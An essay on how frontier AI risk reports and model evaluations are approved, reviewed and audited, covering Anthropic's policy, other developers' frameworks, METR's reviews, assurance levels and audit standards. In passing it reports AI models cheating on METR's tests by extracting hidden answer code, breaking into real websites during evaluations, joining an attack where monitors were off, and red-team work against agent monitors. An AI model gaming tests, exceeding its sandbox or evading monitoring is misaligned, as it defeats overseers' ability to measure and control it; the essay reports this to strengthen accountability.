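### Who approves a risk report at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document about the dangers of its models. A system card comes out with each release. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's public models, plus any internal models that add significantly to the risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, a risk report goes through four steps:

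1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft with the criticisms and approve it.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect members of the board.

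The two approvers decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. Their approval is a sign-off and only partly an attestation, because an executive can find an assessment adequate without checking any of its scores. The policy also doesn't require the experts who write the draft to sign for the scores.

The sign-off also involves more judgment than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put in place the protections required for a given level of capability. The approver then mainly had to decide whether the model had reached that level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead committed to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, so two approvers could now agree about every test result and still disagree about the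 release.

Anthropic's board normally hears about the decision afterwards. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway. Anthropic is right to require this approval, because every company in a race can make that argument about the others.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, oversees its implementation, approves deployment decisions and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy. The policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the position to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. His seniority makes him hard to ignore, but as a co-founder he also has a great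 deal to gain from a successful release.

The same two approvers propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves in consultation with the Trust. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would find a reason to change the threshold. A signatory who can propose a new threshold should at least report any recent change beside the finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on each threshold that had changed.

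These steps apply to risk reports. For the release of a single model, the policy makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant" deployment decisions but sets out no comparable steps. The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 appeared in a system card, so readers can't tell from the policy who challenged it before release or whether the chief executive saw the challenge.

Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Nathan Calvin, a critic cited in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by thezvi, calls it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Whether or not he is right, a sign-off should state which of the two frameworks the approver applied.

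### What happens to disagreement

At Anthropic, the approvers and then the board receive internal criticism along with the draft, so an approver can't easily claim that nobody raised a problem. The public usually doesn't see the criticism.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, from October 2025, was an exception because readers can see who made its main claim, who challenged it and what they still disagreed about. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The report named four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic published the internal review together with one by METR. Anthropic said in its announcement that the authors did not endorse every concern in the reviews, and that more time might have resolved some of the disagreements.

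However, this report was easy to be open about. The model it assessed had not crossed the relevant threshold, so nothing under the company's policy depended on the assessment yet, as Anthropic (2025) noted in the report.

The policy did require the August 2026 risk report, whose cover names no authors. The report includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of Claude's criticisms was that senior staff had contested the risk rating. It is odd for the public to learn of this disagreement from the company's AI. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the criticism, but a paragraph signed by one of the people who disagreed would be more useful to a relying party, because the signer could explain which rating they preferred and why.

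### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI separates advice from approval. Under the April 2025 version of its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework, staff summarize the tests in one report and the safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision.

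The person who approves a release at OpenAI can therefore be identified by their position, but they approve only the release decision. The group that examines the evidence gives advice and does not certify the scores. OpenAI promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees ask for a summary. These records would preserve a dissent if somebody wrote it down, but the company did not promise to publish dissents. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, so they depend on the person they advise.

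Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under its September 2025 framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version listed three councils that might approve the company's response. Committees can bring in more expertise than one executive has. But if the evidence turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to establish which members read it or whether any of them thought checking it was their job.

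The other three companies' 2025 frameworks are thinner on this subject:

- Meta's gives the choice to a leadership team, which can approve a model or ask for more testing.
- Microsoft's gives it to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They rule on a recommendation that covers both the remaining risk and the benefits.
- xAI's proposed a "risk owner" for each area of danger, such as cyberattacks. That is a promising idea for a signatory, although the owner's job was to reduce the risk rather than to vouch for a measurement of it.

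None of the three promised to publish internal disagreement. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has since claimed that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If so, it is unclear whose signature a regulator would ask for.

The descriptions of these five companies come from 2025 documents, and developers often revise such documents. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

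### The Mythos 5.1 system card as an attestation

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 is fairly informative about which organizations did what. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. METR tested how far the model could automate AI research. The card gives only the fields of the individual experts who tried to get weapons help from the model, so readers do not know whom to ask about one chemist's score of zero.

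Anthropic also reports how one contractor, Frontier Design Group, interpreted its own results. The contractor paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the pairs included an expert in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best non-expert pair beat one of the expert pairs on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the model had let generalists largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic states that it agrees.

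Recording this helps a relying party see that the test runner and the developer read the result in the same way. But the result also counts against the finding that the model can't replace scarce experts. Five pairs are too few to settle the matter, and the experts had a modest advantage. Still, Anthropic lists the model's weaknesses in its summary of reasons for the CB-2 finding and omits this exercise.

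In a test of political manipulation, a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and because the test appears saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them.

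Those reasons are respectable, but the company drew no conclusion from a score in the worrying range. The executive summary omits who decided the test was no longer informative and whether they decided before seeing the score. Before approving a conclusion like this, a signatory should ask whether the company would also have set aside a low score.

### The August 2026 risk report as an attestation

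Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models and conduct as of July 15. Its assessment of misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend) is easier to follow than a system card because Anthropic builds it from eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, so an approver who has only an afternoon should use it to examine this claim.

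Anthropic's argument implies that the risk is "very low," but the company rated it "low" because its uncertainty had grown. That caution seems sensible. However, the final rating isn't calculated from the eight claims, so a relying party has to trust the judgment of the people who chose it. A signature would help at this step, where senior staff reportedly disagreed.

The report is strongest on exceptions. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests, first deployed in May 2025, did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even a person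 seeking help with a known weapon.

For 11 months, an Anthropic executive could have signed, in good faith, a false statement that the filters protected the company's models. The filters were never running on traffic from the feedback platforms, so neither testing them nor keeping better records of the tests would have revealed the problem. The executive needed a sub-certification from whoever ran those platforms, stating which safeguards were switched on there.

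Anthropic found a similar fault in its own evaluations after the July incident at OpenAI. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, including some in which its models had broken into real websites. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models and dates the review covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. The answers matter for results the company had already approved, because anyone who signed for an affected evaluation before the review did not know that the test had gone beyond its limits.

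### When the criterion is in dispute

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute as outside testers of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. Despite their involvement, people still disagreed about what the results meant.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 does not cross one of its thresholds, which is for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny a dramatic acceleration given that estimate.

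Some of the disagreement is about which model each side means. METR's estimate refers to a newer internal model, and METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2's parent model that was better at AI research than the released one.

The definition of the threshold matters more. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic looks for AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed, which could happen if progress from other sources declined. So AI could double the pace of research, by METR's kind of measure, without the model crossing Anthropic's threshold.

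An approver could truthfully sign that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, and most readers could still take the signature to mean that AI is not greatly accelerating the company's research. The signed page would need to include the threshold's definition, and preferably METR's figure too.

### What twelve frameworks promised in 2025

Most developers had published much less than Anthropic about who approves what. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

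Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%. That gap was the largest among the four areas in the study.

The median score among the twelve companies for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. It was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision about a model.

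The scores are based on the companies' written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Large listed companies such as Microsoft have internal auditors whether or not their AI frameworks mention them. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had previously published ratings of AI companies, and one of them also led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. Readers who think aviation is a poor model for AI will give the overall percentages less weight, but the finding about risk officers does not depend much on that comparison because it only records whether a framework describes such a job.

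Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes in its version history. In March it published a revised complaints policy that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not use that power for the August report, which thezvi thought was a mistake.

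Under the July changes, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report. However, it now promises the fully unredacted version to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and the others get a lightly redacted version. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those reasons are understandable, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice that an approved report is wrong.

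### Whether developers should approve their own results

The best argument for internal approval is that employees can examine the training data, question the people who ran a test and use versions of a model that outsiders will never see. Even thezvi, a persistent reader, found many of the August report's claims hard to evaluate from outside, especially those about how Anthropic trains its models.

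Internal approval is also faster than outside review. When Anthropic commissions a formal outside review of a risk report, it asks for comments within 30 days, nearly half of the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The 2025 pilot report took 67 days from its evidence cutoff to its final version.

The objection to internal approval is that the approver wants to release the model. A chief executive has investors to satisfy and competitors to beat, and bad results can delay revenue. These pressures can distort approval even if nobody lies. When a worrying score comes from a flawed test, an executive who hopes to release the model will readily dismiss the score because of the flaw. Internal approval can also let weak arguments through. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this part of the February 2026 report did not adequately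 support its conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, but the approval process should have caught the gap in the argument.

One option is to give the person who vouches for results a separate reporting line. A chief evaluation officer could report to a committee of the board, which would set the officer's pay and could block any dismissal. The chief executive would still decide on the release, but could not easily replace an officer who refused to sign. But people outside the product teams tend to hear about problems late, so the officer would need the right to see raw results and security alerts as they come in.

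Another response is internal audit, a department that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. For a system card, the auditors might pick ten published findings and trace each one back through the approval, the draft and the grades to the transcripts. They would check that the model version matched and that every written criticism had reached the approver. Like a laboratory's quality assurance inspectors, they would not judge whether the test was good, so the company would also need expert critics such as the internal team that reviewed the 2025 pilot.

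Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, but does not specify who carries them out or who those people report to. It also commissions an outside review about once a year that covers only whether it followed its main procedures.

In October 2024, Anthropic published an internal review of its first year under the policy. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed evaluations are worse. It may well have been right. But the company had found its own violations, assessed their risk itself and relaxed one of the rules it had broken.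 An auditor reporting to the board would have made those decisions easier to trust.

As a further protection, Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously. At least one of the possible recipients is an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

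A channel like this only works if somebody notices the problem. Because the logging was switched off, nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have seen that the bioweapons filters weren't running on the feedback platforms. The policy also says the channel is for Anthropic staff, but many of the people who know most about a particular result work for other companies. Dyno's graders and the vendors' workers should be able to use it too, and Anthropic could write that into their contracts.

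## How outside auditors and evaluators sign their findings

Outsiders usually have less to gain from a release than the executives who approve it, so a relying party has reason to give their word more weight. How much more depends on which job they did:

- An evaluator runs its own tests on the model. It can vouch for the results and for how it got them.
- A reviewer reads the developer's tests and arguments, and gives an opinion on whether they are convincing.
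- An auditor gathers enough evidence to give relying parties a conclusion about the developer's claim.

An auditor promises the most, because they also promise that they looked in the right places. An auditor who concludes that a model is safe to release without checking biology has made a serious mistake, whereas an evaluator who tests only hacking has made none if the model later turns out to be dangerous in biology.

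### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, gives three purposes for bringing in outsiders.

The first is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own assessment. The outsider may rerun tests with the same prompts and scoring, examine whether a test measures what it is supposed to, or review the reasoning that connects the results to the release decision. The Forum suggests rerunning tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. It also warns that someone who only reads a test's design will not find errors in how staff carried it out.

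Robustness means examining the same claim by a method the outsider chooses, which can include attacking the safeguards. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises from 2026. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, with a Redwood Research employee, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Supplementation means providing expertise or labor that the developer lacks, as Dyno did when it graded the RNA task for Mythos 5.1. A second laboratory could have provided confirmation by rerunning the eight attempts with Dyno's rubric. It could also have run a robustness check by setting its own design problem and giving the model a larger token budget, which would have addressed the worry that the original budget was too small. A reader who sees only a laboratory's name in a system card can't tell which of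 these roles the laboratory played, so the card should state the purpose beside the name.

None of this is an audit, and the Forum's report doesn't cover auditing. Confirmation comes closest, but the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deeply the assessor may look. An auditor can't leave those decisions to the company being audited.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of an AI developer deserves. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The right-hand column below gives a sentence that an auditor could truthfully sign at each level.

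| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What a signatory could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one model through its programming interface, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model can reliably do this task. |
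| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | We reran a sample of the company's tests with consistent results, and its records show that it followed its release procedure. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | We monitored all major training runs and found none that the company had hidden above the agreed size. |
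| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, though a wholly new way of evading the checks could still succeed | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade our checks. |

The sentence for AAL-2 is more cautious than Brundage and colleagues' example, in which the auditor has "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations." Under the methods they list for that level, the auditor reproduces only a sample. A signatory should keep the word "sample," because an AAL-2 audit cannot detect problems in what the auditor didn't sample.

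The name of the lowest level, AAL-1, may also mislead, because "limited assurance" already has a meaning in accounting. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. They still recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year.

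In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. If significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. For now, an auditor should not sign a statement that rules out deliberate deception. Audits at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes and sloppiness. The faults that companies have disclosed so far, such as the setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapons filters, look like such mistakes, but a company that had deceived its auditor would be unlikely to disclose it.

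Several contributors to the proposal work at organizations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Readers may want to discount the contributors' enthusiasm for more auditing, but the contributors are unusually frank about what each level of audit would miss.

A more basic limitation is that the scale measures access and effort. Even unlimited access to a company would not be enough to establish whether skill at an RNA puzzle predicts skill at making weapons. The example for AAL-4 concerns whether a company kept to agreed restrictions, which an auditor can check in logs, rather than what a model is unable to do.

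### When another firm runs the biology test

Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to subcontract specialized work, such as biosafety, from AAL-2 upward. At AAL-2, the lead auditor coordinates the work and takes responsibility for it. A lead auditor might, for example, have to conclude whether a model falls below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold when the partner who will sign is not a biologist. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what taking responsibility involves.

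The firm could hire its own biologists. Auditing standards would then require the partner to direct and supervise them and review their work, paying most attention to the hardest judgments. For the RNA task, the partner would approve the token budget and the rubric before the first run, and afterwards review any grades the biologists disagreed on.

The firm could instead engage a laboratory as a specialist. Under ISA 620, the international standard on auditors' experts, the auditor must assess the laboratory's competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of its work, and examine its assumptions, methods and source data. As under ISAE 3000, the auditor remains responsible for the conclusion, and an ordinary clean report doesn't mention the expert. That keeps responsibility clear in company accounts, but readers of an AI audit would probably want to know who did the biological work.

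Because Anthropic brought in the laboratory, Dyno, an auditor would consider Dyno the company's expert. After checking Dyno's competence and objectivity, the auditor could use its grades as evidence but could not treat them as the audit's own test.

A third arrangement comes from audits of multinational groups, where another firm often audits a foreign subsidiary. Under ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, the group auditor takes full responsibility for the opinion. The report may not mention the other firm unless the law requires it, and must then make clear that the group auditor is no less responsible. To take that responsibility, the group auditor has to be involved in the other firm's work, from assessing the risks to reviewing the results. In the biology case, the lead auditor would tell the laboratory which weaknesses to look for, and could not file the laboratory's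 report without reviewing it.

ISA 600 also requires a group auditor who can't get evidence to find another way to obtain it, or else to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. AI auditors are likely to meet the same obstacle, because a laboratory may refuse to show the lead auditor its test questions if they contain hazardous information. The auditor might then send a cleared biologist to read the questions on the laboratory's premises. If the laboratory refused that too, the auditor should not sign a clean conclusion about biology.

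American rules also allow the lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm, provided the report says so. The report names the other firm and states how large a part of the company that firm audited. For that part, the lead auditor bases its opinion solely on the other firm's report, which readers can also see. An AI version might read: "We audited the developer's findings except those on biology, which [laboratory name] audited. Our conclusion about the biology findings rests solely on that laboratory's report."

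This is an honest solution when the lead auditor can't judge the biology. METR was in a similar position when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate deeply whether this held for weapons or cybersecurity. It also said it had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A named laboratory could have filled that gap with its own report.

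However, dividing responsibility works better for financial accounts than for safety evaluations. An accountant can express a subsidiary's size as a percentage of the group's assets, but a biology test may make up a twentieth of an audit and still determine whether the model is safe to release. Findings can also affect each other. The laboratory may find that the model gives dangerous help with one step of making a pathogen, while the lead auditor finds that the filters block most dangerous requests. Someone must still check whether the filters block that particular kind of help. Firms can divide responsibility for separate findings, but one of them should take full responsibility for any overall conclusion about risk.

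### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported on its own pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated too often for this to work. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

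- With cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
- With the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR does not treat any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR was open that its own test had not settled this question, the most important one, and that its conclusion depended partly on the company's numbers. A bare signature under "below Critical" would have hidden both facts.

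METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported misbehavior by the model, and partly credited extensive monitoring of internal deployments. Weeks later, the model joined the Hugging Face attack during evaluations where those monitors were not running. METR had not said that the monitors covered evaluations, and it had warned that a pre-release test cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring. But a reader could easily have taken its praise to cover more than it did. An auditor who praises a safeguard should list the systems it was running on.

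### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For each main claim, it rates the analysis and the information provided, and states whether it agrees. It agreed with the main conclusions of the 2025 pilot report, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the section on automated research. The reviews also contain a good deal beyond these agreements that matters to anyone relying on them.

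METR accepted the conclusion on automated research despite the gap in Anthropic's argument, because of its own evaluations and because, months after release, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR similarly acknowledges that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible for a reviewer to use such post-release evidence, but an auditor asked whether Anthropic's approval of the release was justified at the time would have to leave it out.

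For the same reason, a METR review with no "critical" issues doesn't mean that the developer proved its case. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. It didn't call any of the problems with the section on automated research critical, but indicated that it might have done so without the outside evidence.

The same review shows what an outsider can find by asking for the underlying records. Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was that Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which is a much weaker claim than "very low." Five people initially chose something more worrying. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned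 from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct this.

Other evidence stayed private. While reviewing the sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points and dropped or downgraded some criticisms because of the answers. Readers often can't see why the answers satisfied METR. One answer concerned a published test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

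METR published the original and updated versions of both 2026 reviews, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered by changing its text. The updated review of automated research assessed changes that Anthropic had not yet made public, so readers could not yet check METR's opinions against the revised text. METR (2026) promised a further review if the public version differed in ways that materially affected those opinions.

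### What companies tell evaluators in writing

Outsiders can't check everything, so they ask the company to confirm some facts in writing. Financial auditors call these written representations. Under ISA 580, the international standard on them, auditors must obtain them from managers with the right responsibilities and knowledge, and they must be dated as close as practicable to the audit report. The standard does not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own.

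METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of ten assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that monitoring likely to catch this had been running. Some covered only what the company knew, such as that it had "no known reasons" to think its evaluation results were particularly misleading.

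Relying parties have the questions, but METR could not publish the answers or even disclose which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. METR also doesn't identify who at Anthropic answered, so nobody outside can judge whether that person was in a position to know.

At least one of Anthropic's answers changed when METR asked for details. METR had asked whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. After METR's follow-up, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied, but if METR had accepted the first answer, it would have been reviewing an argument with a faulty premise.

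METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good way to test those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact people privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, so an evaluator with more time should speak to the engineers responsible for each answer and ask each of them to sign and date it.

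### Who can change the text

Anyone who relies on an outsider's report also needs to know whether the company could have altered or stopped it. METR discloses this in some detail, most recently in its November 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's text, with the terms on which Anthropic gave METR access.

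| METR document | The company's rights | What the company or METR changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. | Nothing |
| Review of the sabotage report, March 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training. |
| Review of automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic had the same rights. | Nothing |
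| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. | Nothing in the conclusions or tone |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. |

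The companies changed little in the first four reviews, which is mildly reassuring. But the public would never see a review that a company had vetoed, so the published ones can't show how often vetoes happen. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that it was doing them. If a review had then failed to appear, people would have known to ask why. Any company that keeps a veto should agree to the same condition.

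In June, METR wrote that readers should not interpret its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight." By its own account, it was working as an evaluator, not an auditor the public could rely on.

The November terms were better because Anthropic could no longer block METR's main conclusions. METR also had much deeper access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes about 11 weeks of work with internal data and employee interviews. In length and access, this work was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although it covered only one question and used data that Anthropic supplied.

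The redactions took away much of the benefit for everyone else. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a second auditor bound to secrecy, who could confirm that it supports the published conclusion.

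METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, but readers might well take it for METR's finding. A named signatory on the report would make it easier to tell her view from METR's. METR's reviews of the pilot and sabotage reports carry only the organization's name, whereas Illinois law calls for the lead auditor's signature.

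Payment is less of a concern at METR than at most audit firms. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, although it does use significant amounts of free computing tokens from the companies it assesses. It still depends on those companies for access, and a company that disliked a review could decline the next one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that it has also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. This meant the companies could not edit the results, but METR also had no one there to answer its questions.

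### Standards for AI audits

AI auditors have no settled standard for how much testing justifies a conclusion about what a frontier model can do. The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that assessors design and analyze their studies in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. These bodies certify companies against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might show that a developer has a process for reviewing evaluations, but it would not show that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2. A customer who saw the certificate next to a system card could easily think it did.

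The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of independent organizations that evaluate AI. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These conditions would help with vetoes and lack of access, but they don't determine how strong a conclusion the evidence can support.

A lead auditor could take the wording and strength of the conclusion from ISAE 3000 and the terms of access from AEF-1. The auditor would still have to use judgment in choosing the biology tests, so the signed report should explain that choice and name the obvious alternatives the auditor left out.

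## What has happened when people signed for others' work

Auditors, laboratory scientists and engineers all follow rules that depend on signatories reading what they sign and asking about anything that looks wrong. Officials have investigated two cases in which many signatories did neither. One concerned the safety of a British military aircraft that later caught fire in flight. The other concerned court papers that American mortgage companies produced in bulk to repossess homes.

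### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to its executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

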